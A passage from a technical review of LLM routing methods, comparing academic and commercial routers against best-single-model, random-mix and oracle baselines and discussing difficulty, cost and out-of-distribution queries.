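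The team describes the plateau as largely intact, which is fair when the routers are compared with the oracle. The improvement is larger when they are compared with the best single model. Several routers with different encoders scored exactly 67.34% on this benchmark, so this is probably the best single model's score. If so, the routers' average gain over that model rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points, or from about 5% to about 13% of the gap between it and the oracle. More data and a trained encoder together also helped more than the sum of their separate gains, so the routers may not have reached their limit.

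Training the encoder also changed the ranking of the methods. RouterDC scored 58.16% on EmbedLLM with frozen encoders, far below kNN. With a trained encoder, it scored 68.17%, the best of the eight methods but only 0.17 points above the best kNN. Comparing methods on the same frozen embedding can therefore underrate those designed to train their own.

### Routers against the best single model

Li and colleagues built LLMRouterBench from 33 models and 21 datasets. The abstract gives the total as over 400,000 results, while the main text gives 391,645. Twenty small models answered questions from 15 of the datasets, and 13 flagship models answered questions from 10. The team trained each router on 70% of the queries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with five random splits.

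On the small models, four of the five routers beat the best single model, Qwen3-8B, by 2.3 to 3.9 points, while RouterDC did worse than it. The best router, Avengers, groups the training queries into 64 clusters and needs no neural network training. MODEL-SAT, which has about 14 billion trainable parameters, scored 0.06 points lower. Replacing Avengers' 7-billion-parameter embedding model with one of 22.7 million parameters lowered its score by only 0.9 points.

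The flagship results include cost. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of a random mix of GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B that costs the same as the router, calculated from the published averages. For routers that cost more than GPT-5, it gives GPT-5's accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of test queries | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.74% | $6.93 | – |
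| GPT-5 (best single model) | 65.96% | $125.60 | – |
| HybridLLM | 57.56% | $18.65 | 56.75% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.71% | $59.15 | 60.24% |
| RouteLLM | 67.67% | $111.26 | 64.73% |
| GraphRouter, set for accuracy | 67.79% | $150.32 | 65.96% |
| Avengers-Pro, set for accuracy | 68.58% | $132.98 | 65.96% |
| Best model for each dataset | 69.16% | $126.26 | – |
| Oracle router | 85.66% | $23.04 | – |

HybridLLM and FrugalGPT did not match GPT-5, and Li and colleagues count this against them. But HybridLLM spent only 15% as much as GPT-5 and did slightly better than a random mix at that cost, so comparing it with GPT-5 partly penalises it for its low-spending setting. FrugalGPT, a cascade, did slightly worse than the mix. All of RouteLLM's gain over GPT-5 came from two datasets, SimpleQA and ArenaHard, where language models graded the answers. Avengers-Pro could also match GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7%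 less money.

OpenRouter's router, the only commercial one in the comparison, averaged 49.67% accuracy on nine datasets. It could not take the tool-use test. GPT-5, which was in the router's pool, averaged 65.56% on the same nine datasets. The router's choices cost $82, compared with $107 for GPT-5 alone, a saving of 23% for a loss of 16 points of accuracy. Qwen3-235B, which was not in the pool, would have scored 57.6% on its own for about $3.

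Li and colleagues trace most of the remaining gap to what they call model-recall failures, in which only a few models can answer a query and the router picks one that can't. On 410 test queries, about 12% of the total, at most three of the 20 small models were right. Avengers chose a correct model on only 24.6% of these queries and EmbedLLM on 23.2%, though both beat random choice, which would succeed on at most 15%.

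### Commercial routers against a random mix

Wang, White and colleagues at Fastino Labs (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They sent each router 800 queries, spread equally over eight categories such as coding, mathematics and office work, and recorded which model it chose. They then ran the chosen models themselves to measure accuracy and cost the same way for every router.

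Their baseline picks at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that match the router's cost. Opus 5 was the most accurate of the 26 models they evaluated, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was 1.6 points behind and cost 96% less. Some routers could not yet use Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the team also mixed two GPT-5.6 models that every router's provider offered. For each router, the table shows the setting that came closest to the mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, with 95% intervals.

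| Router | Cost per 1,000 queries | Accuracy | Against Gemini–Opus mix (points) | Against GPT-5.6 mix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 | +0.1 ± 2.1 |
| Nadir, two tiers | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 | +0.4 ± 2.4 |
| OpenRouter auto-beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 | −1.3 ± 1.7 |
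| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 2.1 |
| OrcaRouter, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 | −8.0 ± 2.6 |

All 14 settings scored below a random mix of Gemini and Opus, and only vLLM's difference could be due to chance. When the team instead compared each router with a random mix of two models that router could use, nine settings scored worse than the mix and five were within the margin of error.

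These results are better evidence about commercial routing as a whole than about correctness predictors, because the six systems work in different ways. OpenRouter picks the models that its users call most often for the type of task. vLLM assigns the query to a category and picks the model with the highest accuracy there, ignoring cost. It was the only router whose accuracy table was filled in with the team's own training data. Azure and Not Diamond estimate how well each model will do on the query, which makes them closer to the predictors in academic work. OrcaRouter learns from results during use, and it did worst even after 1,000 warm-up queries.

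### Why routers avoid the hardest queries

Wang and colleagues describe four patterns in the routers' choices, including one they call difficulty blindness. They define a query's difficulty as the share of the 26 models that fail it, and compare it with the strength of the chosen model using Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Gamma uses every pair of queries that differ in both difficulty and the strength of the chosen model. It is 1 if the harder query always went to the stronger model, −1 if it always went to the weaker one, and 0 if each happened equally often. The commercial routers' values ran from −0.16 to 0.18.

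Weak correlation with difficulty sounds like a defect, but a router that tries to get the most right answers for its money has a reason to behave this way. Under the Rasch model, the gain from using a stronger model with ability θ₁ in place of a weaker one with ability θ₂ is

G(d) = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

where d is the query's difficulty. The slope of σ at z is s(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is largest at z = 0, falls off equally on both sides, and is the same at z and −z. The gain therefore changes with difficulty at the rate

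G′(d) = s(θ₂ − d) − s(θ₁ − d)

When d is closer to θ₂, the first term is larger and the gain rises with difficulty. When d is closer to θ₁, the gain falls. The peak is halfway between the two abilities, at

d = (θ₁ + θ₂) / 2

and the gain there is 2σ((θ₁ − θ₂)/2) − 1. In the earlier example with abilities of 2 and 0, the peak is the 46-point gain at a difficulty of 1. A router with money for a few expensive calls gets more right answers by spending it on queries of medium difficulty.

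The team tested this with Opus 5 and a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b. Using Opus 5 on queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave an overall accuracy 6.3 ± 3.0 points higher than using it on the hardest 20%. It also gave higher accuracy on three of four other data sets, but not on RouterBench.

### Length, source and oversized pools

Another pattern, length reversal, is that routers tended to send queries with long answers to cheaper models in five of the 14 settings, even though longer answers usually go with harder queries (gamma = 0.52 in this data). It arises from charging each query its actual cost.

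The choice rule explains this. In Lee's August 2026 price list, a million output tokens cost $25 from Opus 5 and $3.75 from Gemini 3.7 Flash. If both models write answers of the same length, Opus 5 costs 0.6 cents more for 300 tokens and 12.8 cents more for 6,000. Suppose Opus 5 raises the chance of a right answer by 0.30 in both cases. With λ = 0.1 for each cent spent, the rule subtracts 0.06 for the short answer's extra cost and 1.28 for the long one's, so the router uses Opus 5 only for the short answer.

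In the test with gpt-oss-20b, sending the 20% of queries with the shortest expected answers to Opus 5 gave 59.5% accuracy at $1.03 per 1,000 queries. That was 1.6 points lower than sending it the hardest 20%, at 1.5% of the price. Wang and colleagues call this accuracy hacking, but if every right answer is worth the same to the user, buying the cheap ones is efficient. It is a mistake only if long answers tend to be worth more, and a benchmark that gives each query one point can't measure that.

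The routers also tended to send most queries from one source, such as a single benchmark, to the same model, which the team calls semantic matching. On a scale from 0, where the source had no influence on the choice of model, to 1, where it fully determined the choice, all the routers except OrcaRouter scored between 0.36 and 0.79. Within a source, hardly any of them sent the harder queries to stronger models. Routing by source beat a random mix of models at the two smallest budgets when the team used actual costs, but not when it assigned every query the model's average cost. Much of the apparent benefit seems to have come from sources with short answers.

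Some routers also choose among far too many models. OrcaRouter used 96 models for the 800 queries, and few of them offered the best accuracy at their price. To test how many models a router needs, Wang and colleagues gave an imaginary router perfect knowledge of each query's difficulty and let it pick its models and thresholds on the test queries. Its accuracy with two models was never more than 1 point below its accuracy with a larger pool. This router sends harder queries to stronger models, so the test doesn't account for specialists, which are the other reason to have a large pool. Li and colleagues also found that adding models to a pool of moderate size improves even the oracle's accuracy only a little, and that a few well-chosen models can beat a larger random selection.

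### Rewarding effort on hard queries

Wang and colleagues propose a different way to score routers, with three changes:

1. They split the queries into a hard band, which at least half of the 26 models fail, and an easy band. The hard band contains 26.2% of the test queries. A router should send as many hard queries as possible to the strong model while keeping accuracy high and cost low on the easy band.
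2. They charge every answer from a model that model's average cost, whatever its length.
3. They judge a difficulty predictor by how well it orders queries within each source, so that recognising the source earns nothing.

The first change depends on a value judgement, which the team states openly. If every model fails a query, the usual score is the same whichever one tried. The team holds that users would prefer the stronger model to try, and would call it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. A stronger model might well get closer to a solution, which pass-or-fail marks can't show. But the team offers no evidence about what users want, and presents the change as optional for readers who disagree. The new score leaves out accuracy and cost on the hard band, so a router could earn full marks there by spending heavily on queries that the strong model also fails.

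The second change has a similar problem. It stops a router from gaining by picking short answers, but companies pay for the tokens they use, so a router that ignores length will raise some of their bills.

To show that a router can avoid the four patterns, the team built one that chooses between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5. It estimates each query's difficulty from the activations of Qwen3.5-27B, using the neural network that Varshney and colleagues designed, and sends queries above a threshold to Opus 5. The table compares this router and a difficulty oracle with the random mix at matched cost, using the usual scoring. The oracle uses each query's true difficulty to send the hardest queries to Opus 5 first. The team repeated the comparison with gpt-oss-20b as the weak model.

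| Weak model | Cost per 1,000 queries | Random mix | Team's router (points) | Difficulty oracle (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $10 | 81.2% | −0.1 ± 0.3 | −0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $20 | 81.3% | −0.2 ± 0.4 | −0.2 ± 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $40 | 81.5% | −0.4 ± 0.8 | +0.2 ± 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | $10 | 57.4% | −1.5 ± 0.5 | −1.9 ± 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | $20 | 59.3% | −2.8 ± 0.8 | −3.8 ± 0.5 |
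| gpt-oss-20b | $40 | 63.2% | −4.6 ± 1.3 | −6.4 ± 1.1 |

These figures are for a difficulty predictor trained on the same categories as the test. As designed, the router tended to send harder inputs to stronger models, with a gamma of 0.74 to 0.81 between difficulty and model strength, but it was no more accurate than the random mix. It did better under the revised scoring. With the first pair, it sent more of the hard band to Opus 5 than the random mix did at the same easy-band cost, while easy-band accuracy stayed within noise. With gpt-oss-20b, it also raised easy-band accuracy.

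### Comparing the three studies

The baselines make the results look more contradictory than they are. This table shows how much the best router in each pool gains over a simple baseline. The figures for RouterBench and EmbedLLM are the estimates derived above.

| Study and pool | Baseline | Best router's gain (points) | Remaining gap to oracle (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, RouterBench | best single model | about 0.1 | 11.3 |
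| Lu and colleagues, EmbedLLM | best single model | about 6.7 | 30.5 |
| Li and colleagues, small models | best single model | 3.9 | 19.7 |
| Li and colleagues, flagship models | best single model | 2.6 | 17.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, commercial routers | random mix | −1.0 | – |

The academic routers were trained on queries from the same benchmarks as the test queries, but most of the commercial ones were not. That may be why the academic routers usually gained something and the commercial ones didn't. The model pools also differ. EmbedLLM, which had the largest gain, used 112 models that are much more varied than a handful of current frontier models.

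### What limits the routers

The studies offer three explanations. Lu and colleagues argue that predicting correctness from the query alone is the bottleneck, and suggest also giving routers part of a model's answer. Wang and colleagues argue that current models specialise too little for a router to exploit, and that a good pair of models leaves little to gain from routing.

The main evidence that queries lack the information a router needs is how little the predictors improved. Trying six encoders, 13 times as much data and a trained encoder moved the average by 1.24 points. Wang and colleagues also found that ten times as much training data didn't help their predictor order queries by difficulty within an unfamiliar category. But the text could still contain a signal that these methods miss. Varshney and colleagues' activation router closed 46% of the measured gap in its frontier pool,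 far more than any router in *The Routing Plateau* seems to have done on Nine-by-30k. No router can close the part of the gap that comes from lucky answers, which Chen measured separately.

Wang and colleagues tested for specialisation in a way that doesn't depend on the query's text. They started from the Rasch model and added up to eight further dimensions in which models could have different strengths:

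P(model i answers query j correctly) = σ(θ_i − d_j + p_i · f_j)

Here p_i describes the model's strengths and f_j describes the query's demands. Each prediction of whether a model would succeed on a query used values of d_j and f_j estimated from the other 25 models' results on that query. A real router never has these results. The eight extra dimensions lowered the average log loss only from 0.27 to 0.24, so the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 76% to 79%.

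This can be consistent with the oracle's large lead in the other two studies, which shows that models often succeed on different queries, if most of those differences follow no pattern that carries over from one query to another. For example, a model may know one fact that the others don't, and its results on other queries wouldn't show this. Grading can also add differences that don't carry over. About two thirds of the Nine-by-30k test queries are reading-comprehension questions, many of them graded by word overlap with a reference answer, and this group had the largest gap to the oracle. A model that happens to phrase an answer like the reference gets credit, and may do so in all ten samples.

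Lee's table of models by task type also suggests that most of the predictable differences lie between types of task. It recovered 21 of the 29 questions that routing could have improved, and splitting the task types by language recovered only 2 more.

The idea that two good models leave little to gain from routing fits the Gemini–Opus results, where the models differed by 1.6 points, but it can't be the whole explanation. gpt-oss-20b is far weaker than Opus 5, which leaves a lot of room for routing to help, yet both the trained router and the difficulty oracle did worse than a random mix with that pair. They spent money on the hardest queries, where answers are long and Opus 5 often fails too. The test also doesn't show how much a better router could gain from Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, because the difficulty oracle uses how hard a query is, not which of the two models will get it right.

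For current frontier models, the test with 25 other models' results is the best evidence that the models specialise too little, because a lack of information in the query's text can't explain its result. Results differ for older and more varied pools. On SPROUT, Wang and colleagues found that routing by source beat routing by difficulty, which suggests that some of its models do specialise.

Running the same test on the Nine-by-30k pool would help separate the remaining explanations. If the other eight models' results predicted the ninth's success much better than the query's text does, the models would have regular strengths that current predictors miss. If they predicted it no better, most of the gap would come from one-off differences and luck, and better encoders or more training data would be unlikely to close it.

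## Queries unlike the training data

Most results so far come from test queries drawn from the same benchmarks as the training queries. Once a router is in use, people may send it queries that no benchmark covers. Researchers call queries out of distribution when they come from a different mix of tasks than the training data. The predictor still returns a probability for such a query and the router still picks a model, usually with no sign that the prediction may be unreliable.

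### What can change

| What changes | Example | Can reweighting the training data repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | users send more programming queries | yes, if the training data include every task |
| Difficulty within a task | school algebra instead of olympiad problems | only if the predictor's features reveal difficulty |
| Wording | short, misspelt requests instead of exam questions | only if some training queries have similar wording |
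| Language | Swahili instead of English | only if some training queries are in that language |
| Relation between query and success | a provider updates a model | no |

Reweighting gives each training query a weight

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

which is how common such queries are in use divided by how common they are in the training data. The builder then refits the predictor with these weights. Estimating them takes a sample of users' queries but no marks.

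Suppose 80% of the training queries are about mathematics and 20% about programming, and users send the opposite mix. Candidate A is right on 90% of mathematics queries and 50% of programming queries, and candidate B is right on 70% of both. A predictor that doesn't distinguish between the subjects estimates A's accuracy at 82% and B's at 70%, so the router always picks A, which is right only 58% of the time on the new mix. Weighting the mathematics training queries by 0.25 and the programming ones by 4 lowers the estimate for A to 58%, and the router switches to B.

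Weighting also reduces the effective number of training queries to (Σw)² / Σw², which here is about 308 out of 1,000. A predictor that already separates the two subjects doesn't need the correction, because its estimate for programming doesn't depend on how many programming queries arrive. The cost weight λ may still need retuning, since a mix with more hard queries can push spending over the budget.

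Reweighting can't make up for types of query that are missing from the training data. For example, no set of weights could make Paganelli and colleagues' English training problems represent Swahili ones. Reweighting also fails when the features don't capture how the queries differ from the training data. If easy and hard algebra problems have the same embedding, they get the same weight.

Rewording can also change whether a candidate gets a query right, as *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* notes of small models.

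### Choosing a model for an unseen task

Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues (2023) tested routing on new tasks in *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets*, and later tests followed their design. They used 29 datasets from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, and 18 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They held out one dataset at a time, trained the router on the other 28, and used the held-out dataset's unlabeled queries to choose a single model for the whole dataset.

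Their correctness predictor g_m(x) is kNN with five neighbours. On the held-out datasets, it predicted whether a model would be right or wrong correctly only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Shnitzer and colleagues therefore asked how to choose well with an unreliable predictor, and compared three scores for each model. The first is the average prediction over the n queries of the new task:

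S₁(m) = (1/n) Σᵢ g_m(xᵢ)

The second is the share of queries on which the prediction exceeds a threshold t, such as 0.5:

S₂(m) = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 if g_m(xᵢ) > t, otherwise 0]

S₂ can work better than S₁ when the probabilities are badly calibrated but still fall on the correct side of the threshold. The two scores can rank two models differently. A model with predictions of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 has an S₁ of 0.50 and an S₂ of 0.75, while a model with predictions of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 has an S₁ of 0.55 and an S₂ of 0.25.

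The third score allows for the predictor's mistakes. If p_m is the probability that the yes-or-no prediction for model m is correct on this task, the model's expected accuracy is

S₃(m) = S₂(m) × p_m + (1 − S₂(m)) × (1 − p_m)

Suppose model A has an S₂ of 0.80 but its predictions are right 55% of the time, while model B has an S₂ of 0.70 and predictions that are right 75% of the time. S₃ is 0.53 for A and 0.60 for B, so the router chooses B instead of A. S₃ equals 0.5 + (2p_m − 1)(S₂ − 0.5), which moves unreliable predictions towards 0.5. If p_m were the same for every model and above 0.5, S₃ would rank the models exactly as S₂ does.

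Measuring p_m on the new task would take marks that the builder doesn't have, so Shnitzer and colleagues estimate it from the distance between the new task and the known ones:

1. They compute the distance u of a dataset by averaging the cosine distances from each of its queries to the 19 nearest queries in the other datasets.
2. They hold out each known dataset in turn and record its distance u_z together with the accuracy p_z of the predictor for model m.
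3. They estimate p_m for a new task at distance u as a weighted average of the recorded accuracies:

p_m = Σ p_z K_z / Σ K_z, with K_z = exp(−(u − u_z)² / (2 × 0.09²))

If the predictor was 75% accurate at a distance of 0.3 and 55% accurate at 0.5, its estimated accuracy is 65% on a new task at 0.4 and 73% on one at 0.3. The team repeated step 2 with different amounts of the held-out data mixed into training, which gave 4,200 pairs of distance and accuracy for each model.

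S₃ also includes a fallback to the model that did best on the known datasets. The table shows averages over the 29 held-out datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Average size of chosen model (billion parameters) | Chose the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0.662 | 40.3 | 17% |
| S₂ | 0.676 | 44.3 | 10% |
| S₃ with fallback | 0.694 | 49.8 | 48% |
| S₃ with the true p_m | 0.735 | 33.8 | 22% |
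| Best single model (Llama 2 70B) | 0.688 | 70.0 | 100% |
| Best model for each dataset | 0.773 | 29.1 | 21% |

The first two scores did worse than always using Llama 2 70B. S₃ did slightly better than that and chose smaller models. Its gain of 0.6 points closed about 7% of the gap between using the best single model throughout and using the best model for each dataset. The gain is small for this test, because 11 of the 29 datasets have only 40 queries each, and a measured accuracy near 0.69 on 40 queries has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

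Knowing the true p_m would have closed 55% of the gap, so most of the loss came from not knowing how much to trust each prediction. The estimate of p_m was off by 0.116 on average, which is more than the 0.09 by which the predictors' average accuracy exceeded guessing.

### Why the nearest training queries can mislead

In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on RouterBench and SPROUT. They held out one family of queries at a time, such as all of MMLU, and measured accuracy minus λ times cost, averaged over 13 values of λ.

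With the GTE text encoder, more than 95% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own family when that family was in the training data. When that family was left out, 78% of the neighbours on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT came from a single other family. That family was rarely the one whose results best predicted which models would do well on the new queries, and nearest-neighbour routing performed no better than the best single model.

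Torti and colleagues propose Family Adaptation, which works like reweighting the training families separately for each query. A classifier learns to recognise the training families and returns the probability p(f | x) that a new query x belongs to family f. The router then estimates each model's value by

Σ_f p(f | x) × (average accuracy of m in f − λ × average cost of m in f)

Suppose a query from an unseen family looks 60% like science and 40% like mathematics. Model A is right on 90% of science queries and 50% of mathematics queries, and model B on 75% and 80%. The estimated accuracy on this query is 74% for A and 77% for B, so the router picks B if cost is ignored. If all the nearest neighbours had been science queries, it would have picked A.

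The team also replaced the GTE embedding with activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, taken at the last token of the query in layer 21.

| Input and predictor | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each λ | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| GTE embedding, nearest neighbours | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| GTE embedding, Family Adaptation | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Activations, nearest neighbours | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
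| Activations, Family Adaptation | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |
| Activations, Varshney and colleagues' network | 0.6949 | 0.7829 |

Activations improved results partly because the neighbours they found usually had the same answer format as the query, multiple choice or free text. The share with a matching format rose from 76% to almost 100% on RouterBench and from 59% to 90% on SPROUT. Restricting GTE's neighbours to the query's format raised its score to 0.6974 on RouterBench, close to the result with activations, but only to 0.7584 on SPROUT.

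Format affects cost as well as accuracy, because a one-letter answer is much shorter than an essay. On RouterBench, using the activations to predict only cost, and GTE to predict accuracy, already gave 0.6965. On SPROUT, most of the gain came from better accuracy predictions. The team picked layer 21 after exploring RouterBench, so the results on that benchmark somewhat favour the activations.

At λ = 0, no router in this test beat the best single model on the held-out families. All the gains in the table come from saving money on unfamiliar tasks, not from finding a more accurate model.

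Perifanis and colleagues got a similar result when they held out one of their 15 datasets at a time. SeLMRoute's accuracy fell from 72.08% to 67.02%, and routers with four other inputs scored between 65.94% and 67.29%. The best single model, identified with hindsight, scored 69.23% over the whole benchmark.

Smaller changes in the queries reduce performance less. Varshney and colleagues trained routers on 4,722 science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro and tested them on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. Their activation network scored 0.74 points lower than the same kind of router trained on their full dataset. The loss was 0.43 points for nearest neighbours, 4.11 for matrix factorisation and 5.68 for a graph network. All the questions were multiple-choice, which may be why the simpler methods lost less. The full dataset was also larger, so the losses aren't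 due to the change of subject alone.

### Training on several kinds of task

Training a router on varied queries can prepare it for new ones. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called RouterXBench. Its routers choose between Llama 3.1 8B, which could run on a user's own device, and GPT-5. The benchmark measures how well a router predicts the small model's success, the whole system's accuracy at different rates of calling GPT-5, and how both results hold up on new datasets.

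Their own predictor, ProbeDirichlet, reads the small model's activations:

1. It runs prefill on the query and averages the token vectors within each layer, which gives one vector z_l per layer.
2. It combines the layers into one vector, Σ α_l z_l, with positive weights α_l that add up to 1.
3. A linear probe on this vector predicts whether the small model will answer correctly.

During training, the weights α_l are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to 1. Training also fits the distribution's parameters β_l, which determine how much weight each layer tends to get. The random draws stop the probe from relying on one layer. After training, the weights are fixed at β_l / Σ β_j, so parameters of 1 and 3 for two layers give weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

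The random weights made little difference. Across the three training datasets, ProbeDirichlet had an average AUC of 0.687, compared with 0.680 for a plain average of the layers and 0.539 for the last layer alone. The choice of training data mattered much more on new datasets:

| Training data | Magpie (general requests) | MATH | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general requests) | 0.728 | 0.580 | 0.484 |
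| Alpaca and Big-Math | 0.743 | 0.726 | 0.496 |
| Alpaca, Big-Math and MMLU | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.612 |

Each addition raised the AUC on the matching kind of task and hardly changed it on the others. Adding more queries of the same kind helped much less, and going from 4,000 to 8,000 per dataset brought almost no gain. The three test datasets are new, but the full mixture covers their kinds of task. When training left out a kind of task, as with knowledge questions in the first two rows, the probe did no better than guessing on it. Extra data didn't help Wang and colleagues' predictor on an unfamiliar category either.

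On the new datasets, ProbeDirichlet averaged an AUC of 0.655, compared with 0.552 for a neural network that used text embeddings. When the router could send only a small share of queries to GPT-5, accuracy was 60.9% with ProbeDirichlet and 58.2% with the neural network. The gain in accuracy is smaller partly because GPT-5 may also answer incorrectly when the small model does. The main results come from one pair of models and a single training run.

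### Routers that recognise the topic but miss the difficulty

A router can perform poorly even on a familiar topic if the new queries are easier or harder than its training queries. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested this with the DSC ("Diverse, Simple, and Categorized") benchmark. Many of its queries, such as "Calculate 15 - 62?", are so simple that a weak model should answer them as well as a strong one.

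They tested three of Ong and colleagues' routers, which were trained on human votes and judged comparisons, and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. The table shows the share of queries that each router sent to the stronger of its two models.

| Router | Simple programming | Easy LeetCode problems | Simple arithmetic | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 4% |
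| BERT | 100% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 92% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Llama models | 32% | 24% | 70% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Claude models | 30% | 7% | 64% | 10% |

The three vote-trained routers sent nearly every mathematics and programming query to the strong model, including the easy ones. The Bedrock routers did this less often, but they still sent about two thirds of the simple arithmetic queries to the stronger model.

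Adding mathematical or programming keywords to requests for writing or role-play changed the chosen model in 98% of cases on average. RegexRoute lost less than a point of accuracy when a language model reworded its queries without changing the task. These results are not directly comparable, because switching models lowers accuracy only if the new model does worse.

The router sent most harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral 7B, which complied with all of them. GPT-4o refused the plain requests but complied with 60% of those that used elaborate persuasion. Of the 48 harmful requests sent to Mistral 7B, 45 closely resembled training examples, so the router may have copied a pattern in its data. A predictor trained only on which model gives the better answer doesn't account for safety.

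Kassem and colleagues used one default threshold for every category. When they raised it from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of MT-Bench mathematics questions sent to the strong model fell from 100% to 0%. The router had evidently given all these questions similar scores. Raising the threshold to save money on easy arithmetic would therefore send hard mathematics to the weak model too.

### Retrieving past results

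Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and Gourru (2026), in *Generalising LLM Routing using Past Performance Retrieval*, propose a router that should adapt to new queries and candidates without retraining. It works as follows:

1. The router embeds the query and retrieves the 40 most similar past queries.
2. It collects their similarities to the new query and every candidate's scores on them.
3. A small attention network uses both to decide how much each past query should count for each candidate.
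4. A second small network turns the weighted scores into one predicted score per candidate.

The networks never receive a candidate's name, so adding a new model requires only its scores on the past queries. On ordinary test splits, this router did about as well as a plain average over the 40 neighbours, scoring 90.6% against 90.7% on SPROUT and 63.1% against 62.7% on EmbedLLM. The best single models scored 90.7% on SPROUT and 58.7% on EmbedLLM.

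The team then reduced the history on another dataset, FusionBench, to 1% of its training data, or 53 queries. Both methods did as well as with 535, and the clusters that UniRoute uses did worse. Varangot-Reille and colleagues conclude that a very small history is enough. But with only 53 queries, kNN's 40 neighbours make up three quarters of the history, so its predictions are nearly the same for every query. Since kNN did no better with 535, most of its accuracy on this test probably comes from favouring the models that are best overall. Lai and Ye's results with few labels support this, since plain averages beat weighted kNN there.

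Another test used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite 3,000 queries from each of three benchmarks as short, informal questions without answer options, like those people send to chatbots. The highest accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.0 points. Both the history and the test queries were rewritten, so the test doesn't show how a router would perform if it learned from exam questions and then received chat messages. It also appears to reuse the candidates' scores on the original wording.

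### Falling back to the best single model

The simplest safeguard is to use the best single model whenever the router isn't confident in another choice. Shnitzer and colleagues switch to the model with the highest S₃ only if

P(its accuracy on the new task > accuracy of the best single model) > 0.6

They estimate this probability by simulating the marks of both models many times. Suppose both have a p_m of 0.7, and S₃ is 0.60 for the new choice and 0.58 for the best single model. With 40 queries in the task, the new choice scores higher in about 53% of simulations, so the router falls back to the best single model. With 1,000 queries, it scores higher in about 83%, so the router uses the new choice.

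The larger sample makes the rule too confident, because the simulation treats p_m as known. The average error in p_m was 0.116. In this example, an error that size would change S₃ by about 0.06, three times the difference between the two models. More unmarked queries don't reduce that error. The fallback sent 48% of the held-out datasets to the best single model, but the published results don't show how S₃ would have performed without it.

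Torti and colleagues' results support falling back to the best single model when only accuracy matters, since none of their routers beat it on unfamiliar tasks at λ = 0. When cost matters too, a full fallback may give up savings that a router with a better input could have achieved.

A fallback also needs a way to identify risky queries. Perifanis and colleagues used the uncertainty in JEV's answers about the query. On familiar kinds of queries, this uncertainty ranked the router's mistakes slightly better than the gap between the top predicted scores did. They then set a cut-off on familiar data and applied it to unseen domains, where it rejected about 3% of the queries. Accuracy on the rest was 65.38%, compared with 65.32% without rejection. JEV can classify a query as needing exact mathematical reasoning with little uncertainty, even if the predictor has never learned which models are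 good at it.

### Warnings based on distance

A query's distance from the training data measures more directly how unfamiliar it is. Shnitzer and colleagues tested this on MixInstruct, using 100,000 training queries and 11 models. On the full test set, their kNN router scored 74.75 on an automatic measure of answer quality, compared with 74.68 for the best single model and 77.67 for the oracle router. The router's score moved closer to the oracle's as they restricted the test to queries with nearer neighbours in the training data.

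On HELM, S₃ also ordered the models more accurately for datasets close to the training data. That comparison combines runs that mixed different amounts of the new dataset into training. Adding queries from a dataset brings it closer to the training data and also adds labels for whether each model answered those queries correctly, so the improvement can't be attributed to distance alone.

A router can choose badly even when a query is close to its training data. Kassem and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each test set and the routers' training data. Their simple programming queries were closer (0.69) than MT-Bench (0.65), yet the matrix factorisation router sent all of them to the expensive model. A distance warning wouldn't have caught this, because the queries were unusual in how easy they were. Distance also doesn't show whether a new query needs the same model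 as its neighbours, which was the problem on Torti and colleagues' held-out families.

### A few labels from the new task

Shnitzer and colleagues also added a few marked queries from the new dataset to the training data, up to 50 per dataset. Adding 5% of a dataset, which is 2 queries for the smallest and 50 for the largest, raised the predictors' accuracy from 0.59 to 0.65 and led to noticeably better model choices with all three scores. With more marked queries, S₁ overtook S₃, because nearest-neighbour predictions are better calibrated on queries like the training data and need less correction.

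Labeling just 4% of each dataset was enough for a pool of models with at most 13 billion parameters to match Llama 2 70B. This is strong evidence that fresh labels help, since they came from the same task that the router then had to handle. The results varied a lot with which queries the team labeled, and it suggests choosing the most informative ones instead of drawing at random.

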